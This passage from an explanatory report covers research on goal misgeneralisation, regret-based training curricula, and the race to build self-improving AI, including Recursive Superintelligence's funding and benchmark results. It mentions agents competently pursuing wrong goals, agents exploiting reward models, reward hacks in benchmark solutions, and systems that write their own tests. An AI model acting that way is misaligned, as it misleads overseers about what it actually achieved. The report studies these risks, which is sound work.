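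They also want continuous testing instead of a single check before release. The tests would become harder or change subject as the system gained abilities, and testers would attack the whole process rather than one finished model. They suggest using language models to invent the attacks, as Rainbow Teaming does. Changing the tests makes scores harder to compare over time, since a higher failure rate could mean a more dangerous system or a harder test. Developers could keep some of the old tests, but a system that trains continuously may learn to pass those without becoming safer.

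### Can a curriculum correct the wrong goal?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific safeguard in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The team was mostly from universities but included Michael Dennis of Google DeepMind, who had helped develop the regret-based curriculum methods described earlier.

If a simulated mouse is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. Ordinary training does little to correct this because the mistake rarely lowers the mouse's score. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict on a fraction α of training levels, a mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most α on average. When α is 0.001, training that gets within 0.01 of the best average score can easily leave the wrong goal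 in place.

A curriculum that looks for high regret should concentrate on exactly those levels, since the mouse could have reached the cheese and didn't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works under ideal conditions. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy π that comes within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels Λ:

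V(π, Λ) ≥ max V(π′, Λ) − ε

Here V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The agent can't do much worse than the best policy even if every level it meets after training has the cheese away from the corner.

The proof assumes that the curriculum can find the levels with the highest regret and that the reward is correct on them. It covers only levels the curriculum could have produced. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything, because training then can't remove all of its regret on some levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the refinement proposed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* could address this.

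### The maze experiments

The researchers built three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on 256 levels of the conflicting kind.

| Environment | Rewarded goal | Tempting substitute | Conflicting levels needed for ordinary training to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
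| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, usually in the same place | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test levels had ten keys and three chests, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake wasted time collecting them.

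Ordinary training was domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from the chosen mixture. The alternatives were the version of PLR that learns only from replayed levels, and ACCEL, which also edits levels. The researchers ran each alternative with two measures of regret. The practical measure treats the highest score so far on a level as the best possible. The exact measure uses a program to calculate the best possible score, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

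In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels conflicted, and some did so with fewer. Ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every share of conflicting levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

The agents that failed did well on ordinary levels, and on conflicting levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. This competence distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from learning badly.

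The regret-based methods took up to twice as long to run because they have to try levels before choosing which to use, but extra time alone doesn't explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave ordinary training 1.5 billion steps instead of the usual 200 million. This helped when 0.1% of levels conflicted. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

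### Where the method failed

The worst failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical measure did worse than ordinary training. That measure depends on the agent having already done well on a level at least once, which is unlikely to happen by chance when chests are scarce. ACCEL then edited levels based on misleading estimates of regret. Developers can seldom calculate exact regret, so this result matters more in practice than ACCEL's success with the exact measure.

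The methods also need a way to produce conflicting levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but couldn't move the cheese out of the corner, so it couldn't create conflicting levels when the starting set had none (α = 0). When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL learned the right goal even from such a set. A generator that can produce a wide range of environments, such as Genie, could help for the same reason, although the experiment did not use one.

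The researchers tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions and nothing else changed. Some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

Using regret to choose levels was also important. When the researchers instead favoured levels with the lowest scores, about 80% of the stored levels in most Cheese in the Corner runs were impossible to solve, and the resulting agents performed badly even on ordinary levels.

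The experiment used toy mazes with a reward that is never wrong. In a loop like SIMA 2's, the reward model might score reaching the corner as reaching the cheese, and the estimated regret on levels where the two goals conflict would then be zero. The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen curriculum can correct a wrong goal when the scoring is right, but the method can't correct wrong scoring.

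### Later work

No direct follow-up appears to have tested the method in a larger environment or with a language-model judge. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses the method's weakest part, the estimate of regret. The paper's measure compares the scores the agent expects at different points along its route. Suppose the agent expects 0.3 at the start and later reaches a spot from which it expects 0.8. If the maze is predictable, the agent's expectations are accurate and any discount for delay is ignored, a better policy could score at least 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.5.

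This doesn't require the agent to have solved the level. However, overconfident expectations can make impossible levels look promising, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. That is reasonable for their aim of training more capable agents, but it could be a serious drawback for addressing goal misgeneralisation, because a mouse that always goes to the corner never solves the levels that would correct it.

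In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how the order of training affects an agent's goals. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then trained most of them on a second object. When they offered the agents pairs of objects, preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's preferences.

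A self-generated curriculum is a much longer sequence of tasks than the one or two stages Brown and Young used, so early choices by the task setter might leave preferences that later tasks don't remove. This possibility is a reason to examine an agent's training history, but Brown and Young did not test such long sequences or regret-based training, so it is not yet a finding about open-ended systems. Their agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

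Researchers also lack an agreed threshold for failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a 2022 formal account of goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to earn a low reward but doesn't specify how low. Without a threshold, two laboratories could run the same test and disagree about whether the agent passed.

### What Google DeepMind says it did

DeepMind's announcements of Genie 3 and SIMA 2 say that the developers worked with the company's Responsible Development & Innovation team. The SIMA 2 announcement cites the agent's ability to improve itself as a particular reason for care, but does not say what the team examined, what it would have considered unacceptable, or whether the review changed the training.

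DeepMind also limited access. It first offered Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators, and SIMA 2 to a small group of academics and game developers. Google later gave AI Ultra subscribers access to Project Genie, an experimental prototype based on Genie 3. Rivas and Kumar reported that subscribers also got access to Genie 4 in November 2026. These limits reduce the number of people who could misuse a system, but they don't affect what an agent learns while training inside the company.

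Published tests, such as the robotics team's search for unsafe behaviour in simulated scenes, are more informative than these assurances, but they cover other risks. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable safety test of SIMA 2's practice loop, such as a check for whether the agent learns the wrong goals or tries to exploit the reward model.

DeepMind's broader safety documents do consider AI that speeds up AI research. Its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety describes a feedback loop in which automated research produces better AI, which then automates more research, and treats this loop as plausible enough to plan for. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra protection, has two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other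 if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

Both thresholds concern a model's abilities or effects, not how it was trained. An agent could set its own tasks for months without reaching either threshold if it was learning to play games rather than to do AI research.

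## Who took up the agenda, and who objected?

Eight Google DeepMind researchers claimed in a conference position paper that any artificial superintelligence must be open-ended. Google DeepMind does not appear to have adopted that claim, though its safety framework covers the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. A startup co-founded by the team's former leader has since raised $650 million to pursue the idea.

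### Did Google DeepMind adopt the claim?

Hughes and colleagues wrote that the ingredients for AI that is open-ended to a human observer were already in place. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that there "may be only a few remaining steps" to achieving this with foundation models.

The company makes weaker claims in its own announcements than those in the 2024 paper. When they presented Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", because agents can train in the worlds they generate. AGI is a lower target than ASI, and their statement doesn't rule out other routes. They used the word "open-ended" for some of DeepMind's earlier research and for Genie 3's capabilities, but did not mention superintelligence. When Google released Project Genie, it wrote that building AGI requires systems that can navigate the diversity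 of the real world. Someone could agree with both statements and still reject the 2024 paper's conclusion.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, hinted in 2023 that the company was testing ways to combine the strengths of AlphaGo with the knowledge of large models, The Decoder reported. That resembles one of the paper's four paths, reinforcement learning on top of a foundation model, but a developer might take that path only to get better answers to fixed problems. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, co-wrote the scheme from which Hughes and colleagues took their definition of ASI. That scheme doesn't require open-endedness.

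DeepMind publishes other accounts of how advanced AI might arrive. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. They compare this with earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the evolution of multicellular organisms and human culture. Hughes and colleagues also took human societies as a model of endless invention, so the two accounts are compatible, but the essay is mainly about how to organise and govern many agents.

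### How did researchers and the press respond?

Hughes and colleagues presented their paper in July 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The organisers gave it a 15-minute talk in a session on agents and world modelling, whereas most accepted papers get only a poster. In 2025 Rocktäschel gave a keynote on open-endedness at ICLR, another leading conference.

In a talk the same year, Edward Hughes argued that open-endedness was becoming the central organising principle of AI. Air Street Press, owned by an investment firm, published an enthusiastic account. Hughes proposed a "Popperian AI", named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation. A language model would propose theories, write experiments that could prove them wrong, and use the results to improve itself.

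He also described experiments with the Donor Game, in which language models decide how much to give one another and revise their strategies as they play. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became cooperative, while GPT-4o agents became risk-averse. The results suggest that language models can produce and select variations on a strategy. They are weak evidence that models can do the same for scientific theories, because people designed the game and its payoffs.

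Hughes responded to safety worries by arguing that societies already raise new intelligent beings without disaster. Education, institutions and social norms shape children, and he thought they could shape AI too. But children inherit a human psychology and take years to grow up, while a developer can copy an AI agent thousands of times in a day. Air Street Press noted that the approach would need visibility, control and aligned incentives, and that nothing guarantees these today.

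The Decoder reported the 2024 argument accurately but said that Google's Gemini had not yet produced breakthrough innovations and could barely keep up with GPT-4. This doubt was reasonable at the time, but the mathematical results of 2026 have removed much of it.

Later press coverage used "open-endedness" more loosely. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes it as building software that can run for days, months or years in pursuit of goals set by researchers. A program that counted upwards for a year would fit this description but not the 2024 definition. Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026), in Der Spiegel, comes closer, describing an algorithm that looks for ever harder problems and learns from each one. This describes a self-generated curriculum but omits the observer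 included in the 2024 definition.

Academic critics have concentrated on the definition (Zhu and Van Roy) and on safety (Sheth and colleagues). Neither criticism directly addresses the paper's central claim, that an ASI has to be open-ended, so that claim has received little response. Much of the public debate in 2026 was instead about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces AI.

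### Recursive Superintelligence

Rocktäschel left DeepMind to found Recursive Superintelligence with Richard Socher, its chief executive and a former chief scientist at Salesforce. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) lists six other founders: Jeff Clune, Josh Tobin, Tim Shi, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Alexey Dosovitskiy. Tian had been a research director at Meta, and Dosovitskiy helped invent a widely used type of image-recognition network. Four of the company's employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

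In April 2026 Pratty reported that Recursive had raised $500 million. By its public launch in May, the total was $650 million, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The company had fewer than 30 employees and, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, had published no concrete technical results.

GV and Greycroft led the investment, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also contributed. GV is the venture capital arm of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet has a stake in both the new company and the laboratory that Rocktäschel left. Another investor, Amplify Partners, quoted the POET paper when it announced its investment. These investments show that open-endedness now has commercial backing, but they are poor evidence that it will work, because a small chance of an enormous return can justify an investment that will probably fail.

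In its launch statement, Recursive Superintelligence said that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that recursively improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation" (quoted in Tech.eu, *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*, 2026). The company plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences.

This position combines a claim about self-improvement with a claim about how to achieve it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also pursuing self-improving AI, but they have not made open-ended algorithms their defining method. If either succeeded through ordinary optimisation towards fixed scores, that would confirm the claim about self-improvement but contradict the one about open-endedness.

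Rocktäschel's argument draws on science fiction writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. The Decoder reports that Recursive hopes to get past this barrier by automating the scientific method. But the 2024 paper called for open-ended systems that keep producing things people can learn from. If people already can't keep up with science, automated discovery will make keeping up harder unless the system also becomes much better at explaining its results.

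GV says Recursive's system will identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its code, but people supplied its benchmarks. A system that writes both its code and its benchmarks could miss the same failures in each, as a task setter and a judge can.

### How soon does the company expect to succeed?

Socher told The New York Times that the technology he and his co-founders envisioned would take years. The company's first goal is a system as capable as "50,000 PhDs", according to GV. The Next Web reported that the company plans to launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system to the public by mid-2026.

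In July 2026, Clune gave Schlak a more precise forecast, with about a 10% chance of self-improving AI arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. The Next Web reported that he gave a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement. Clune's two-year window ends only a few months earlier. He and Clark may mean different things by self-improvement, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 10% and 60%.

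### The first results

In June 2026 Recursive released results from an automated research system. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how the system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It pursues many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive tested it on three benchmarks.

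| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model you can in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs that run on graphics chips | 0.699 out of an estimated limit of 1 | 0.754 |

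Bits per byte measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unfamiliar text, so lower is better. On this task the system beat the best solution from a public project in which dozens of people worked with hundreds of AI agents. Before comparing the two, Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the public solution and averaged its score over ten runs.

The researchers also started the system from a much more basic model, which it improved from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying language models may have learned many of the public techniques in training, so the system may have combined known methods rather than rediscovered them.

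In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that the system did more than tune settings and had found "truly interesting novel ideas". One was a new way to give the network information about short sequences of text. An independent comparison with the literature, like the one Jaffe and Sherburn made for TasteVal, would help establish how new these ideas are.

At the end of July, Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement to supply Recursive with computing power. The announcement still relied on the same three benchmarks and said the results had "outpaced years of community-driven optimization". Recursive did beat records built up over a long period, but its speedrun record is only 2.8% faster than the old one, which doesn't show that the system could have made all the earlier progress by itself.

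Gains on such small tasks also may not carry over to the training of large models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related speedrun. The researchers said they had no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale up or that developers would use them in real training.

Socher said Recursive's results were not true recursive self-improvement. He said that would require an AI to recognise its own shortcomings, have access to every part of its own training and build the changes into its next version. Recursive's system improved other, much smaller models and some chip software.

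The benchmarks also provide little evidence for open-ended search in particular, because each had a fixed score. Recursive could measure the contribution of open-ended search as the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers did, by comparing the system with a version that uses the same models and computing power but always builds on its best result.

### Can AI improve itself without people?

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June 2026 that such systems still depended on humans in two ways. People decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. Yang considers this second problem, verification, the main obstacle. If the AI can't tell whether a change helped, the process may stop after one round.

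Clune was more optimistic, telling Schlak that solutions already exist for every obstacle and only need refinement. He compared self-improving AI with image generation before 2016, which was crude but became realistic within a few years. Image generation shows how fast a field can advance, but self-improving AI may not follow the same course. The comparison is also a poor guide to verification, because people can judge a picture at a glance, while testing a new training method may take a long and expensive training run.

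Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine, agrees with Clune that AI will overcome these barriers. He expects the real leap to come later, when robots can operate the tools and machines needed to build more robots. If he is right, a company that works only on software could automate much of AI research and still be some way from that leap.

The newest test of self-improvement supports some of Yang's doubts. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, collected 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers, covering work such as choosing training data and designing model architectures. Each task gives an agent a working baseline and measures how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

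share of gap closed = (s − b) / (m − b)

Here, s is the agent's score on a hidden test, b is the baseline's score and m is the best possible score. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63/89, or 71%, of the gap. The best of 13 leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks that involved pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

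Even a low percentage can represent a real advance, because the best possible score on a task may be unattainable. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible score, but no language model can predict ordinary text perfectly. With zero as the target, Recursive's record on NanoChat would close just 2.8% of the gap from the previous best under this formula. No particular percentage marks where self-improvement begins.

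In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away until he considered how fast AI was improving in fields where a program can check the answers. He also cites METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

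*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, cites the same study. It reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the last year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed what METR considered its most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. The report also appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

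Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to want the missing evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Even if the estimate is right, a one-time doubling of speed is different from a process that keeps accelerating. The Next Web considers it an open question whether each round of improvement will make the next one larger or smaller.

The total gain from repeated self-improvement depends heavily on whether each round adds less or more than the one before. Suppose the first round makes an AI system 10 points better on some scale. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each adds 10% more, the total passes 150 points after ten rounds and 570 after twenty. Recursive's published results give the gain from only one research effort on each benchmark, so they can't show which pattern its system would follow.

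### Recursive's case for safety

Clune helped to write the first paper on the safety of open-ended search, and in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* he says he has lost sleep over the danger. He gives three reasons for continuing. He thinks the benefits, such as cures for diseases, will probably outweigh the harms. He believes people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should take part. He also expects open-ended methods to help find and fix weaknesses in AI systems, as Rainbow Teaming does.

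The argument from inevitability is the weakest of the three. Even if someone will eventually build self-improving AI, another well-funded company may make it arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research. The argument supports working on safety, but someone could do that without trying to build the technology. Rainbow Teaming's mixed results partly support Clune's third reason.

Clune writes that Recursive will prioritise safety and increase its efforts as the technology becomes more powerful. His essay does not say what tests a system must pass, what result would make the company pause, or who outside it would check.

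In an interview with Thought Economics, Socher argued that several superintelligences would reduce the risk of catastrophe towards zero. He reasons that any system can be attacked in only a fixed number of ways, so if AI makes each attack almost free to try, defenders can try them all first and protect against each one. He gives the example of an engineered virus. People who want to prevent such an attack have far more resources than those who want to carry it out, he says, so they could develop a vaccine against all such viruses.

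After finding a weakness, someone still has to make the vaccine and get it to billions of people before the virus spreads. The number of possible attacks may also be finite but very large. If a system has 1,000 weaknesses and defenders have an independent 99.9% chance of fixing each, the chance that they fix them all is only about 37%. Several superintelligences trained in similar ways might also share a flaw, which would make them less able to protect people from one another.

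Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a survey of 25 AI experts. Twenty rated automated AI research a severe and urgent risk, and 23 said it could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which machines design ever better machines. The sample is too small to represent the whole field.

### Ineffable Intelligence and other departures

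David Silver, co-author of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also left DeepMind to pursue superintelligence. The company confirmed his departure in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Silver has said his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, will try to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". It raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in what Kahn calls Europe's largest ever seed (early-stage) funding round (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Google Cloud supplies its computing infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

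Silver's aim sounds much like open-endedness, but he disagrees about the value of human knowledge with Hughes and colleagues, who want foundation models to guide the search. Kahn explains that purists such as Silver want AI to discard human knowledge and learn from first principles. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one move looked like a mistake to expert commentators but later proved crucial. Human judges might have trained the program not to play it. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence for building on human knowledge, because they came from language models that had first learned from human text. However, nobody has compared the two approaches directly on such problems.

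Four of the six "cofounders" who later joined Silver had also worked at DeepMind. Kahn says a wave of such departures has contributed to a perception that the laboratory is struggling.

Rocktäschel is the clearest departure among the 2024 paper's eight authors, and it is uncertain how many of the others remain at DeepMind. Edward Hughes was a staff research engineer there when he gave his 2025 talk, and Jack Parker-Holder co-signed the Genie 3 announcement that August. The three people who signed the Genie 4 announcement for Google DeepMind in October 2026, Raia Hadsell, Diego Rivas and Hang Qi, did not co-write the 2024 paper. Their signatures don't establish who leads the Genie project day to day. The open-endedness team has continued under Roberta Raileanu, who co-wrote the 2026 report on the Gemini agents that finished Minecraft.
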